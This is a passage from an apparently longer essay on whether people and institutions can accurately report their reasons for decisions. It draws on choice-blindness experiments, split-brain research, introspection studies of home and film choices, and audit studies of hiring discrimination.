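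In the pension study, McLaughlin and Somerville collected 115 explanations that people gave after missing a swap. In 20% of them, people gave reasons that fitted the new fund and clashed with the old one. For example, one person who had chosen low-risk American and European bonds praised the economic boom in Asia. In 62%, people described the fund they had originally picked, although the screen showed a different one. In the remaining 18%, people gave vague or irrelevant reasons, or none. The raters agreed with one another only moderately well and had been told to be cautious about calling anything a confabulation, so the true share may be somewhat higher than 20%.

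Missing a swap is therefore a different mistake from inventing a reason. Most of these people seem to have remembered what they wanted but not checked the screen. The reasons they gave may even have been their real reasons for their original choice, though the screen showed a different fund. An official who signs the wrong form could likewise give good reasons for the decision she believes it records.

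The Lund group has also studied opinions. *Choice Blindness* reports that the effect occurs with moral judgments on hotly debated political topics, and that in a study a week before the 2010 Swedish general election it could strongly influence how people intended to vote. The overview gives no figures for either claim. These findings suggest that choice blindness extends beyond matters of taste, though an opinion that a trick can shift may have been weakly held to begin with.

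Defending a choice they did not make may change what people prefer later. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, swapped faces in the same way and then had people choose and rate faces again. According to the group's overview, participants came to prefer the face they had originally rejected. If a man's preference changes as soon as he picks up the wrong card, he may be telling the truth about what he likes now and be mistaken only in thinking that he liked it a minute ago. His answer is still wrong, because the experimenter asked why he made his choice, and what he likes now did not cause it.

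The shift in preference is another reason to be careful about demanding explanations. The insurance manager who writes "too little experience" on a form may become more convinced that the applicant was a poor one. The face experiments cannot show whether giving an explanation has this effect, because participants both believed they had chosen the face and explained why. Either could have caused the shift, and the title of the 2013 article emphasizes the belief.

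### Did people really fail to notice?

The participants may have noticed the swap and kept quiet out of politeness. If so, any reasons they gave were closer to polite pretexts than to confabulation. Hall and colleagues replied that their shoppers had no reason to hide it, because everyone knows that a second spoonful can taste different from the first. The researchers had also explained the trick before asking whether anyone had noticed, which should have encouraged people to say they had. Many participants reacted with surprise or disbelief. Those who missed a swap were also as confident in their choice as those who had received the right jar, which would be odd if they had secret doubts.

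A related test removes the deception by telling people to look for false feedback. Gabriel Vogel's thesis at Lund found that people still missed it, which politeness can hardly explain. The 2005 researchers, by contrast, had no doubt that most participants would catch the swaps immediately if the task were to find them.

A newer challenge is that people may detect the swap without reporting it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence of "covert detection" from behaviour and pupil size. People's pupils can widen in surprise even if they never mention being surprised, so covert detection need not mean that anyone was lying. It would mean that "blindness" is too strong a word, and that the person who gave the explanation had some of the information needed to correct it.

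Forgetting could help explain why people miss the swap, but it would not make their explanations any truer. Participants who had forgotten which woman they pointed at could have said so, and very few did. There is also some evidence that people looked properly at the options and that memory was not the main problem. In the Lund experiment with men's faces, eye tracking confirmed that participants looked at the pictures both before and after choosing. The supermarket shoppers said the samples were easy to tell apart, with average ratings of 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. McLaughlin and Somerville asked their participants five questions about the task at the end, and those who remembered more were not significantly better at catching replacements, although the researchers admitted that the quiz was a crude measure of memory.

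The strongest objection is that little depended on these choices. The psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard raised it in 2006, and Hall and colleagues conceded that anyone would notice a stranger in place of their spouse at the altar. Hall and colleagues had tried to raise the stakes by promising half of the shoppers the jam or tea they chose as a gift. For jam this made no difference. For tea, shoppers who expected the gift detected fewer of the swaps (19.6%) than those who did not (46.3%). The researchers thought that shoppers with nothing to gain had probably over-reported, but those expecting the gift may also have been less inclined to complain.

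Participants in these studies had little at stake, only a free packet of tea or an imaginary pension, and McLaughlin and Somerville called for studies in which people stand to gain or lose money. Their results do suggest that care helps. Each extra minute spent on a portfolio went with a 4-point rise in the chance of catching a replacement, and each correct answer on a short test of financial knowledge went with an 8-point rise. Each additional fund lowered the chance by 6 points. It would therefore be wrong to apply the laboratory rates to a surgeon's decision to operate or a board's decision to close a factory. The rates are a better guide to routine work, such as a manager reading her sixtieth job application of the week. She has little more at stake than a shopper choosing a tea, although the applicant has a great deal at stake.

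Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the Lund procedure, but for some choices an expert interviewer guided participants in describing how they had chosen. With this guidance, participants detected the swap in 80% of cases, compared with about 20% in the Lund experiments. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide, as Nisbett and Wilson had claimed, but can become aware of it through specific mental acts.

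The improvement is large, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a person can detect a swap if he knows which face he chose, even if he doesn't know why he chose it. Somebody who spends several minutes describing a choice with a skilled interviewer will probably remember the face better, but may remember it perfectly and still give the wrong reason for having liked it. To show that guided people know their true reasons, an experimenter would have to influence their choices in a known way, as Nisbett and Wilson did, and see whether people identified that influence in the interview. The study does establish that the high rate of missed swaps is not fixed, and that the way somebody asks for an explanation affects what people notice.

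### A picture for half a brain

The split-brain patients are a closer match for the manager who rejected the applicant than the participants in the choice-blindness studies are, since those participants had to explain something they had not done. The patients explained their own actions, and the experimenters had chosen the cause of those actions.

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that joins the brain's left and right hemispheres, so that a seizure in one cannot spread to the other. According to Scientific American's *Spheres of Influence*, seizures fell by 60 to 70% in most patients, and most seemed unaware of any change in their thinking.

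The experiments rely on how the eyes connect to the brain. When a person looks straight at a dot, whatever appears on one side of it goes to the opposite hemisphere. Normally the two hemispheres then share this information across the corpus callosum. Each hemisphere also controls the fingers of the opposite hand, and in most people speech depends on the left hemisphere. If an experimenter flashes a picture to the left of the dot for about a tenth of a second, then in someone who has had the surgery, the information stays largely in the right hemisphere, which usually does not control speech.

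In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga looks back on the split-brain research he began with Roger Sperry and the surgeons Joseph Bogen and Philip Vogel. Patients could name a picture that appeared on the right. When it appeared on the left, they said they had seen nothing, yet could point to a similar object.

Later Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux ran the test that made the split brain famous, with a patient known as P.S. They showed him a chicken's claw on the right, which reached his left hemisphere, and at the same time a snow scene on the left, which reached his right hemisphere. He had to point to whichever of several other pictures went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. The experimenters then asked him why.

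He replied that the claw went with the chicken and, in the wording of a Gazzaniga caption published by The Planetary Society, "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". The experimenters knew that the snow scene was the true reason for the shovel. If they had shown that hemisphere a different picture, his left hand would probably have pointed at something else. But the claw had reached the part of his brain that controls speech and the snow scene had not, so he linked the shovel to the only picture he could talk about.

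Gazzaniga and LeDoux named this ability the interpreter. In their view, the left hemisphere constantly looks for explanations of what happens, including the person's own behaviour, and produces one even when it lacks the relevant facts. Gazzaniga's other evidence includes a test by George Wolford in which people guess whether a light will appear at the top or bottom of a screen. The light appears at the top on a random 80% of trials, so the best strategy is always to guess the top, which is right 80% of the time. People instead look for a pattern and guess the top on only about 80% of trials, which makes them right about 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Rats learn to choose the top every time, and so did the right hemispheres of split-brain patients. The left hemispheres looked for a pattern, and when Gazzaniga's colleagues asked the patients why they guessed as they did, they always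 had a theory.

Gazzaniga also describes once accepting a plausible but wrong explanation himself. He and Alan Kingstone flashed "bow" to one hemisphere of a patient and "arrow" to the other, and the patient drew a bow and arrow. They took this to mean that the hemispheres had combined the words. But when they flashed "sky" and "scraper", the patient drew a sky above a scraping tool instead of a tall building. Each hemisphere had directed its own drawing on the same sheet, and the first result had only looked coordinated. They found their mistake by changing the words, a kind of counterfactual test that P.S. could not run on himself.

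The philosopher William Hirstein writes in *Self-Deception and Confabulation* that three syndromes most often produce confabulation: the split brain; anosognosia, in which patients do not recognise their own disability; and Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder. Patients who cannot answer a question about their deficit give a false or irrelevant answer instead of admitting the problem.

### Few patients, and unusual ones

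Everything known about the split brain comes from a small group of patients. Gazzaniga acknowledges that the first three were unusual because their right hemispheres could handle some language, while most people's cannot handle even the simplest language.

P.S. was an even more unusual case. He was a right-handed boy who had severe convulsions at about the age of two, starting on the left side of his brain, and had his operation in January 1976. LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga (1977), in *A Divided Mind*, report that his right hemisphere understood written and spoken language better than that of any other split-brain patient. It could not speak, but he could arrange Scrabble letters, usually with his left hand, to answer questions flashed to it. When asked this way what job he would choose, he spelled "automobile race", though aloud he usually said he would be a draughtsman. LeDoux and colleagues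 warned that his case showed what was possible and should not be taken as normal for a right hemisphere.

This warning also applies to the claw test. P.S. may have been unusually good at following instructions with his right hemisphere, and a patient who was worse at it might never have pointed to the shovel. One boy's answer also can't show how often patients invent explanations. Patients in the early experiments often just said that they had seen nothing. A patient called Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after "Texas" appeared on his left, and de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) report in *Split-Brain* that what he said about it showed no insight into why he had drawn it. A patient can lack that insight and admit it, which is the honest response to a movement he cannot explain.

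De Haan and colleagues, a group that includes researchers on both sides of the main disputes, set out where they agree and disagree. They agree that the operation disrupts a great deal. Most patients cannot say whether two shapes are the same if one lies to the left of the dot and the other to the right. But the separation is incomplete. When something appears anywhere they can see, patients can report that it appeared and roughly where. They can do this with either hand and even in words. When the early patients said they had seen "nothing", they may have meant that they could not identify what they saw. Patients also differ, partly because surgeons cut every direct connection between the halves of the cortex in some, only the corpus callosum in others, and an amount in between in the rest.

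The group disagrees about why patients remain so unified. Information may travel through deeper parts of the brain that the surgeons left intact. Each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. Or patients may have learned to pass themselves signals, such as a tiny movement of the eyes or face that tells one hemisphere what the other has received. The group also disagrees about whether a split-brain patient has one conscious mind or two, and considers the evidence too thin to decide. Elizabeth Schechter, a philosopher in the group, argues in The Brains Blog's *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* that the operation leaves two thinkers who are still one person.

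Much of this disagreement can stay unresolved when the question is whether P.S. gave his true reasons. If he had two minds, one explained what the other had done, and if he had one mind with poorly connected information, he explained his own act without the relevant part. Either way, his explanation that the shovel was for the chicken shed was wrong. The disagreement matters more for Gazzaniga's account of the interpreter, in which one hemisphere comments on the behaviour of the other. That account is too simple if responses are largely unified, as de Haan and colleagues think they are under certain conditions.

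It is harder to generalize from patients to everyone else. P.S. had to guess because information about the snow scene did not reach his left hemisphere, as it would in a healthy brain. The choice-blindness experiments partly fill this gap, because their participants were healthy and some of them also made up reasons from whatever was in front of them. But swapped photographs are rare too, and neither line of research shows how often people confabulate when nobody has interfered with the choice or the brain.

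### A spokeswoman for a department she cannot see

Organizations often have one person decide and another explain. If the comparison held, it would therefore be useful to compare P.S. to a company whose press office had to explain a decision by a department it could not observe.

Suppose an insurer stops covering houses on a street because a new map in its underwriting department shows that the street is at risk of flooding. The company's spokeswoman has not seen the map, but she has a report about burglaries in the area, and when a journalist calls she says the company withdrew because of crime. The flood map corresponds to the snow scene, the burglary report to the claw, and the withdrawal to the shovel. Her explanation is plausible and uses the information she has. The journalist could not find the mistake by asking her to be more specific, since she could keep giving details about burglaries,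 but someone who had seen the map would recognize it at once.

An important difference is that the spokeswoman knows she did not make the decision, while P.S. apparently took the act to be his own and did not know he was guessing. Confabulation requires that ignorance. If the spokeswoman presents a guess as fact, she is bluffing, and she could instead have said that she would find out. She comes closest to confabulating when she believes a briefing that mentions only crime, but then she is repeating someone else's error.

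The spokeswoman can also call the underwriter. Split-brain patients can do something like this only in a limited way. In one experiment that de Haan and colleagues describe, the experimenters flashed a digit to Joe's right hemisphere. He guessed aloud while his left hand pointed up or down to mean "higher" or "lower", until he said the correct number. One interpretation is that one hemisphere was getting the answer from the other, although he may have known the number all along and had trouble saying it. A company can build a far better channel by letting the spokeswoman question the underwriter or giving her the file, and it can prevent the mistake P.S. made by forbidding her to answer until she has used that channel.

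It would not help if the underwriter is wrong about his own reasons. The analogy assumes that somebody in the hidden department knows why the company withdrew, much as the experimenters knew about the snow. In the choice-blindness studies there was no such person, because nobody had chosen the dark-haired woman. And an underwriter may be no better than a shopper at saying what influenced him. He may cite the flood map even though he had already decided that the street's residents made too many claims and would have withdrawn without it. The spokeswoman would then accurately pass on a mistaken explanation. To check it, somebody would have to give him the same street with a map showing low flood risk and see whether he still withdrew.

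## When do people know why they chose?

Split-brain patients and people holding the wrong photograph explain themselves wrongly because surgery or an experimenter has kept facts from them. Most choices involve no such interference. Someone looking for a flat reads a list of features, cares about some more than others, and picks a flat. The first step of the argument is that people often report reasons that were not causes, and the strongest evidence against it comes from choices like this. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make a hundred such choices, estimated from the choices what had mattered to each person, and compared the estimate with what the person said had mattered.

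### A hundred homes

The researchers recruited 900 Americans in three groups of 300. Two groups chose between homes to rent. For each choice, they saw a table comparing two homes on nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and had to wait seven seconds before picking one. Everybody in the first group saw the same hundred pairs, while each person in the second saw a different set. The third group chose between real films that differed in plot, dialogue and so on, and at the end had to watch the trailer of a film they had picked. The researchers asked people how they had chosen only after the last choice.

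An invented example with three features shows what they were looking for. Clara and David are choosing between homes. Each home has a score on each feature from 0 (the worst on offer) to 1 (the best). A weight measures how much a feature counts in a person's choices, and it is negative if the person avoids the feature. Clara and David make the same choices, so the same weights describe them both.

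| Feature | Home A | Home B | Weight in their choices | Clara's report | David's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Quiet | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A home's value is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. Home A comes to 0.72 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.86, and Home B to 0.40 + 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.80, so they both pick A. If A had been no larger than B, its total would have dropped to 0.54 and they would have picked B, so size is a true reason for the choice. In the experiment, the researchers worked backward from the scores and the hundred choices to find the weights that best predicted the choices.

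Clara's report is accurate. Each of her numbers is within 0.1 of the real weight, and the correlation between her numbers and the real ones is 0.98. David believes he cares most about kitchens, but his correlation is −0.33. If he had used the weights he reports, he would have picked Home B.

Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts that people might take instead of adding up weighted scores. A person can decide on a single feature, count every feature she cares about equally, or notice only which home is better on each feature and ignore by how much. Some of these combine, which makes six possible methods including the full calculation. If Clara had counted her three features equally, she would have picked Home B. Only 40% of the participants seem to have used the full calculation. Earlier studies of people's weights had assumed that everybody did, which probably distorted their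 estimates of how well people knew themselves.

| | Homes, same pairs for all | Homes, different pairs for each | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported with estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Same, without people who used one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average gap between reported and estimated weight | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| People who named their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

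About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single feature. They could get a perfect correlation by naming it, and most did. The second row leaves these people out, and the figures fall only a little. People's scores also reflected more than knowing which features they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues looked only at each person's three most heavily weighted features, the average correlations were still 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42.

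People knew less about how they had combined the factors than about which factors they had cared about. Across the groups, 35% to 47% identified their method correctly, far more than the sixth expected from guessing, but more than half of each group got at least part of it wrong. If officials are similar, a statement such as "I gave the most weight to medical need" is more credible than "I considered all the factors together", since an official who decided on one factor might sincerely say the second.

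Morris and colleagues also described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists who had not heard of it and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. Senior faculty were the least accurate, at 0.32. The experts were almost exactly right about the method, predicting that 36% would name it correctly. They therefore underestimated how well people know what they care about, at least in choices like these.

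### Could a stranger have done as well?

People can accurately report why they chose something without looking inward. Clara might notice that she keeps picking large homes and conclude that she cares about size, as anyone watching her could. This is why Nisbett and Wilson wanted people's reports to be more accurate than outsiders' guesses before crediting them with self-knowledge. But the outsiders in their study of a job applicant had read only one-line summaries of the facts and had never seen anyone's decisions.

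Morris and colleagues gave their observers far more information. Each observer was paired with one of the original participants, saw the same hundred tables, learned after each one which option that person had picked, and had to press the same button. They then answered the same questions about that person's weights and method. Unlike the original participants, the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

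The people who had made the choices still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. They were also 24 to 35% more likely to name the whole method correctly. This is hard to reconcile with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people and observers are equally accurate because both consult the same common theories. The participants' accuracy alone would have fit that view, since size and kitchens are the kind of plausible cause that Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report correctly.

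Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know many private facts about themselves, so they could reply that Clara may simply know that she hates small homes. She could work out her weights from that without having observed herself deciding. If so, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have given better reports, and observers whose background resembled the other person's should have guessed better. Morris and colleagues tested both predictions and found neither effect. They acknowledge that this does not settle the matter, and suggest changing people's choices through a subtle visual cue and asking whether they can report the change.

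Someone who asks an institution for its reasons does not need to settle that dispute. An owner who wants to know why a manager prefers certain suppliers needs an accurate answer, whether the manager reaches it by introspection or by reasoning from what she knows about herself. The observers' results show that the decider is the best person to ask, but that a stranger with a complete list of her choices can work out a fair part of the answer.

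Accuracy varied widely around these averages, with some participants almost perfectly accurate and others worse than chance. Part of this variation is noise, because each person's correlation is calculated from only nine features. Morris and colleagues found no reliable predictor of accuracy among reasoning ability, attention, experience and how much insight people felt they had into themselves. An employer therefore could not identify the managers who know their own reasons by asking them whether they feel they do.

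### What the task left out

The table listed every feature that could matter, including traffic, so participants did not have to notice any of them for themselves. Morris and colleagues think it plausible that people are less aware of features that nobody spells out. They also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, though not that questions would follow. The final figures exclude 49 to 65 of the 300 people in each group, for reasons such as failing to understand the questions or admitting that they had paid little attention, and such people may be common among those who fill in forms at work.

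This study also had no hidden influence. In the stocking study, shoppers missed the effect of position, which no one had listed for them. Here the researchers randomized which option appeared on the left and excluded anyone who chose the same side more than 80% of the time. This was a sensible way to remove people who were just clicking, but it also removed anyone on whom position had a very strong effect.

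Morris and colleagues call their accuracy figures lower bounds, because any error in their estimates of the weights would make people look less accurate than they were. That is right for random error, but it doesn't account for causes outside the nine features, which neither the estimated weights nor the questions included. Someone swayed by a pleasant street name could have scored a perfect 1.0 without ever mentioning it.

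The choices were also easy to be honest about, since few people would mind admitting that they ignore kitchens. Morris and colleagues point out that when people make choices about other people, they may prefer not to know their own biases, or may know them and not say so. The insurance manager who rejected the applicant with the accent was making that sort of choice. The study is strong evidence that she could say how much she cares about experience, qualifications and references when she compares applicants on paper, but it provides no evidence that she would notice how an accent affects her judgment.

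### Reports made during a task and after it

Morris and colleagues asked their questions after the hundredth choice. Timing was central to an older reply to Nisbett and Wilson. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report whatever they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four items. Some of it passes into long-term memory, and people can often recover it later, though less reliably. If a person never attended to something, he has no memory of it to recover and must infer an answer when asked.

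On this account, the best time to ask is while the person is still working. In one experiment described by Ericsson and Simon, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell patterns apart and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved equally many problems, though those who talked took about 50% longer. What people say while working usually fits what they do. In a card-sorting study by Schwartz, the reason people gave for placing a card was consistent with the placement on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. People were deliberately following a rule in these tasks, so the result is weak evidence about vaguer judgments.

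Ericsson and Simon also noticed, as others had not, that the people in Maier's two-cord experiment who failed to mention the hint, a swinging cord, were those who said the solution had come to them in one step. Everyone who described more than one step mentioned the hint. Ericsson and Simon suggest that for the one-step group, the hint led so directly to the answer that it stayed in short-term memory too briefly for them to report it.

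Ericsson and Simon thought that in most of the other experiments the question came too late for short-term memory to help, but Nisbett and Wilson wrote that people had nearly always answered immediately, often within seconds. Both may be right, because a few seconds of other mental work can make people forget what they had in mind.

Ericsson and Simon also objected that the researchers had asked volunteers about things they could not have remembered. In the electric-shock experiment, volunteers had to explain why they had taken more shock than average, but none of them had compared himself with the average while taking the shocks. Readers of the Updike story had to say how they would have reacted without a certain passage, a reaction they had never had.

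This is a fair defence of the volunteers, but it raises a problem for anyone who wants true reasons. Asking for a true reason always means asking what would have happened without it. A manager can remember that she was thinking about an applicant's experience, but even with a perfect memory she can only infer that she would have hired him with five more years of it. Reported weights let other people draw such inferences and test them. Anyone can calculate from Clara's numbers that she would have picked Home B if the two homes had been the same size, and can then offer her such a pair.

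Asking for reasons during a task may also change how people do it. Gagné and Smith gave people the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of disks from one peg to another. Those who had to state a reason for every move needed fewer moves and did better afterwards on a harder version. In another study, clinical psychologists who had to explain their judgments as they went took two or three times as long and seem to have weighed the evidence differently. An institution may welcome this, because an official who has to write down her reasons before she decides may decide more carefully, and those reasons may then guide her decision. But her notes will describe how she decides when she has to explain herself, which may differ from how she decides the rest of the time.

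Long practice makes people worse at reporting how they do a task. Ericsson and Simon held that as people repeat a task, the intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory and only the result remains. A trainee can often describe steps that her supervisor no longer notices taking.

### Which decisions by officials meet the conditions?

A person's account of a decision is therefore most trustworthy when she attended to the cause, can put it into words, decided recently, and is asked about that particular decision. How firmly she decided may also matter. *People confabulate with high confidence* links confabulation to decisions that rest on "weak internal variables", and a choice between two faces she likes almost equally could be an example.

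In official decisions, the conditions of attention and wording usually hold for factors that the rules name. A housing officer who allocates flats by family size, medical need and time on the waiting list has to look at all three and can easily state them, much like the people with the table of homes. The conditions usually fail for factors that the rules do not name, such as an applicant's manner or the previous file the officer read. They can also fail for skilled judgments. An experienced fraud investigator may recognise a suspicious claim as quickly as people recognise a face, and find it just as hard to say how.

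Explanations of official decisions often fail the test of recency because the officer is typically asked for her reasons on appeal, weeks or months later, when she has handled hundreds of similar cases. Ericsson and Simon expected similar cases to interfere with one another in memory, so she may sincerely recall a detail from the wrong file. Her employer can largely solve this by having her write down her reasons on the day she makes the decision.

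Employers also control how the question is worded, and they often word it badly. Ericsson and Simon compared a person who answers yes to "Did you use X?" with one who mentions X unprompted. They thought the second was far better evidence, because anybody can say yes without remembering anything. A form with a menu of approved reasons has the same weakness as the yes-or-no question. Morris and colleagues also gave people a fixed list, and it worked, but their list contained every feature on which the options differed. A personnel department's menu will leave out some of those features, such as regional accent.

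The psychologist Karl Duncker observed that a report is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits, and this holds even under good conditions. Suppose the insurance manager read the applicant's work history carefully and wrote "too little experience" that afternoon, in answer to an open question about him alone. Her note is good evidence that she thought about his experience, but her not mentioning his accent is no evidence that it made no difference.

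## Do organizations know their reasons better than individuals do?

The second step of the argument is that institutions learn their reasons from people's reports, so if the insurance manager was wrong about her reasons, the firm is wrong too. But a firm also gives its managers criteria, puts them on panels, keeps files and can compare one manager's decisions with another's. Some of these practices make the firm's stated reasons worse than the manager's own, while others let the firm learn things about her decisions that she cannot.

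### Criteria that fit the candidate

An official who has to explain a decision can usually take respectable reasons from the organization's published criteria. If people explain themselves by looking for a plausible cause, as Nisbett and Wilson thought, these criteria make one easy to find.

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested how people use such criteria. They asked volunteers to assess an applicant for police chief who was either streetwise but had little formal education, or well educated but lacked experience on the street. The applicant was also either a man or a woman. Volunteers saw the same strengths in the men and the women, but tended to treat whichever qualifications the male applicant had as the ones a police chief needs. For a post as professor of women's studies, the bias favoured women.

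Suppose the insurance firm scores applicants from 0 to 10 on education and on experience, and lets the manager decide how much each should count. Ruth scores 9 for education and 5 for experience, and Tom scores 5 and 9. If education counts for 60% and experience for 40%, Ruth wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the manager reverses the weights, Tom wins by the same margin. The manager can therefore choose whichever applicant she prefers and accurately write that this applicant had the higher score on the firm's own criteria.

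The people who chose between a hundred pairs of homes could report their weights fairly well, but those weights were fairly stable. A manager whose weights change to suit the candidate has no stable weights to report. She might truthfully say that experience decided her choice this time and never notice that education decided it last time, when the candidate she liked was a graduate.

In six studies covering hiring and university admissions, *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) found that participants justified choices biased by gender or race by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. Norton and his co-authors call this casuistry, and they argue that it makes people look unbiased to themselves as well as to others. If they are right, these justifications are confabulations rather than pretexts.

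The participants in these experiments were volunteers who did not run a police force or university. In a real organization the problem may be worse, because the next person in the chain sees only the finished justification. The head of personnel reads that Tom had the higher score, recognises the firm's criteria, and signs. Two people have then vouched for the reason Ruth is given, though the second had no way of checking it.

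### Three judges without a shared reason

Even if everyone involved reports their reasons perfectly, the organization may still be unable to give a single reason for what it did. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain why in *Group Agency* (2011), with an example that goes back to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges have to decide whether a defendant must pay for breaking a contract. Under the law, he is liable only if the contract forbade what he is accused of doing and he did it.

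| | Did the contract forbid it? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, yet a majority thinks the contract forbade the act, a majority thinks the defendant did it, and a majority thinks he is not liable. If the judges vote on the verdict, the defendant wins. The law offers only two possible grounds for that verdict, that the contract allowed the act or that he did not do it, and two of the three judges reject each of them.

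The verdict still has causes. If somebody had convinced Judge B that the defendant did it, the vote would have gone the other way, and the same is true of Judge C and the contract. Both judges' grounds are therefore true reasons, and the court could truthfully report that one judge relied on the contract and another on the facts. But it cannot give a ground that the court as a body accepts. A clerk who has to write one opinion for "the court" will attribute to it a ground that most of its members deny, even though no judge has confabulated or lied.

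The judges could avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and letting the answers settle the third. The defendant would then lose, although two of the three judges think he should win. But the court's stated reason would be true. It would hold him liable because it answered yes to both questions, and a no to either would have changed the result. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty is general. When questions are logically connected, no voting rule that treats all members alike and handles every question the same way can guarantee consistent answers whatever the members think.

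People often agree on a decision for different reasons. A hiring panel may reject a candidate because one member distrusts her references and another thinks she asked for too much money. The personnel form has one line for the reason, so the chairman writes down whichever objection he remembers or shares.

### What an organization can find out or rule out

An organization can also ask more than one witness. If three people interviewed the applicant and wrote their notes separately, one of them may have noticed that the manager's tone changed when the applicant began to speak. But agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, because colleagues who share ideas about hiring will tend to make the same mistakes, as the readers and outsiders did in Nisbett and Bellows's study. A firm will therefore learn most from a witness who contradicts the others.

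An organization can also rule out some influences on a decision by dividing the work. If a clerk removes the names from the files before the manager reads them, the names cannot have influenced her choice. Her own report could not have established that. The guarantee covers only the names, though. A school or an address may suggest the same things about a candidate, and the manager will hear any accent at the interview.

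Written rules work in a similar way if they come early enough. In another of their experiments, Uhlmann and Cohen had volunteers commit to the criteria before they learned the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared. Because those volunteers could not redefine the job to suit the person, their stated criteria came closer to being their true reasons.

A study of real employers offers some evidence of this. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications from fictitious new graduates to 9,220 American job advertisements in 2016 and 2017, and compared how often employers called back White men and otherwise identical applicants from other groups. A Black man's chance of a callback was 5.1 percentage points lower than a White man's in management jobs and 1.7 points lower in office and administrative jobs. The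 researchers expected smaller gaps where employers could rely on tests, licences and other things they could verify, and larger gaps where they had to judge whether an applicant would fit.

They tested this by randomly giving some applicants a sales internship or a set of programming and data skills. In jobs that left little to the employer's judgment, the internship narrowed the gap between White men and everyone else by 4.1 points, and the skills narrowed it by 3.7. The initial gap in those jobs was only about two points, so the estimates imply that it closed completely, though they are too imprecise to rule out a smaller effect. In jobs that left much to the employer's judgment, the same credentials did not narrow the gap. The researchers randomized the credentials but not the jobs, so some other difference between the two kinds of job might explain the contrast.

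A rule helps only if people follow it. Castilla and Benard (2010) cite a long line of theorists who argue that organizations adopt many practices partly for symbolic reasons, so the practices do not always achieve their stated purposes. Andon Market's written policy on lateness had no influence on Luna for months, so it would mislead an owner who assumed that the dismissal followed directly from it.

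A record is more useful if somebody makes it before the outcome is known. A claims handler who approves a payment that turns out to be fraudulent may later remember doubts he never had, but an assessment he filed at the time can't change to fit the result. A firm can do the same in hiring by collecting every interviewer's scores before the panel meets. It can then compare each interviewer's scores with those the same interviewer gave a hundred other people.

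### 83,000 applications

Economists have found out what influences employers' decisions without questioning anyone who works there. They send fictitious job applications, varying one detail at random, such as the applicant's name, and count the replies. This is a counterfactual test of an organization. Most such studies had tested whether employers in a market discriminate on average. In *Audits as Evidence* (2019), Patrick Kline and Christopher Walters showed how to assess individual employers, and they then ran an experiment with Evan Rose that was large enough to do so.

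The experiment, which Kline, Rose and Walters describe in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), covered 108 companies that employed about 15 million people in total. The researchers aimed to find 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different county, so that no single branch or hiring manager could account for a company's results. They sent each vacancy up to eight applications, in pairs a day or two apart. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. A computer chose the other details at random, including schools, previous jobs and age. Between October 2019 and the spring of 2021, with a break of several months for the pandemic, the researchers sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs. They counted every employer who phoned, emailed or texted within 30 days.

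Employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjusting for the other details that varied, the gap was 2.1 points, or about 9% of the rate for Black names. Names can also suggest a family's wealth or education, but the researchers found no clear differences in contact rates between first names within each race and sex, so race seems to explain the gap.

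The gap varied a great deal from one company to another.

| | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in contact rate | 2.1 points in favour of white names | About zero |
| Typical spread across companies (standard deviation) | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Share of lost contacts due to the most biased fifth of companies | 46% | 56% |
| Companies identified with high confidence | 23 against Black applicants | 1 against men |

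The least biased fifth of companies accounted for less than 5% of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and these differences cancelled out on average. An organization that checks only its average can therefore miss bias. For example, a conglomerate could find no overall gap between men and women while its clothing chain and its wholesaler had large gaps in opposite directions.

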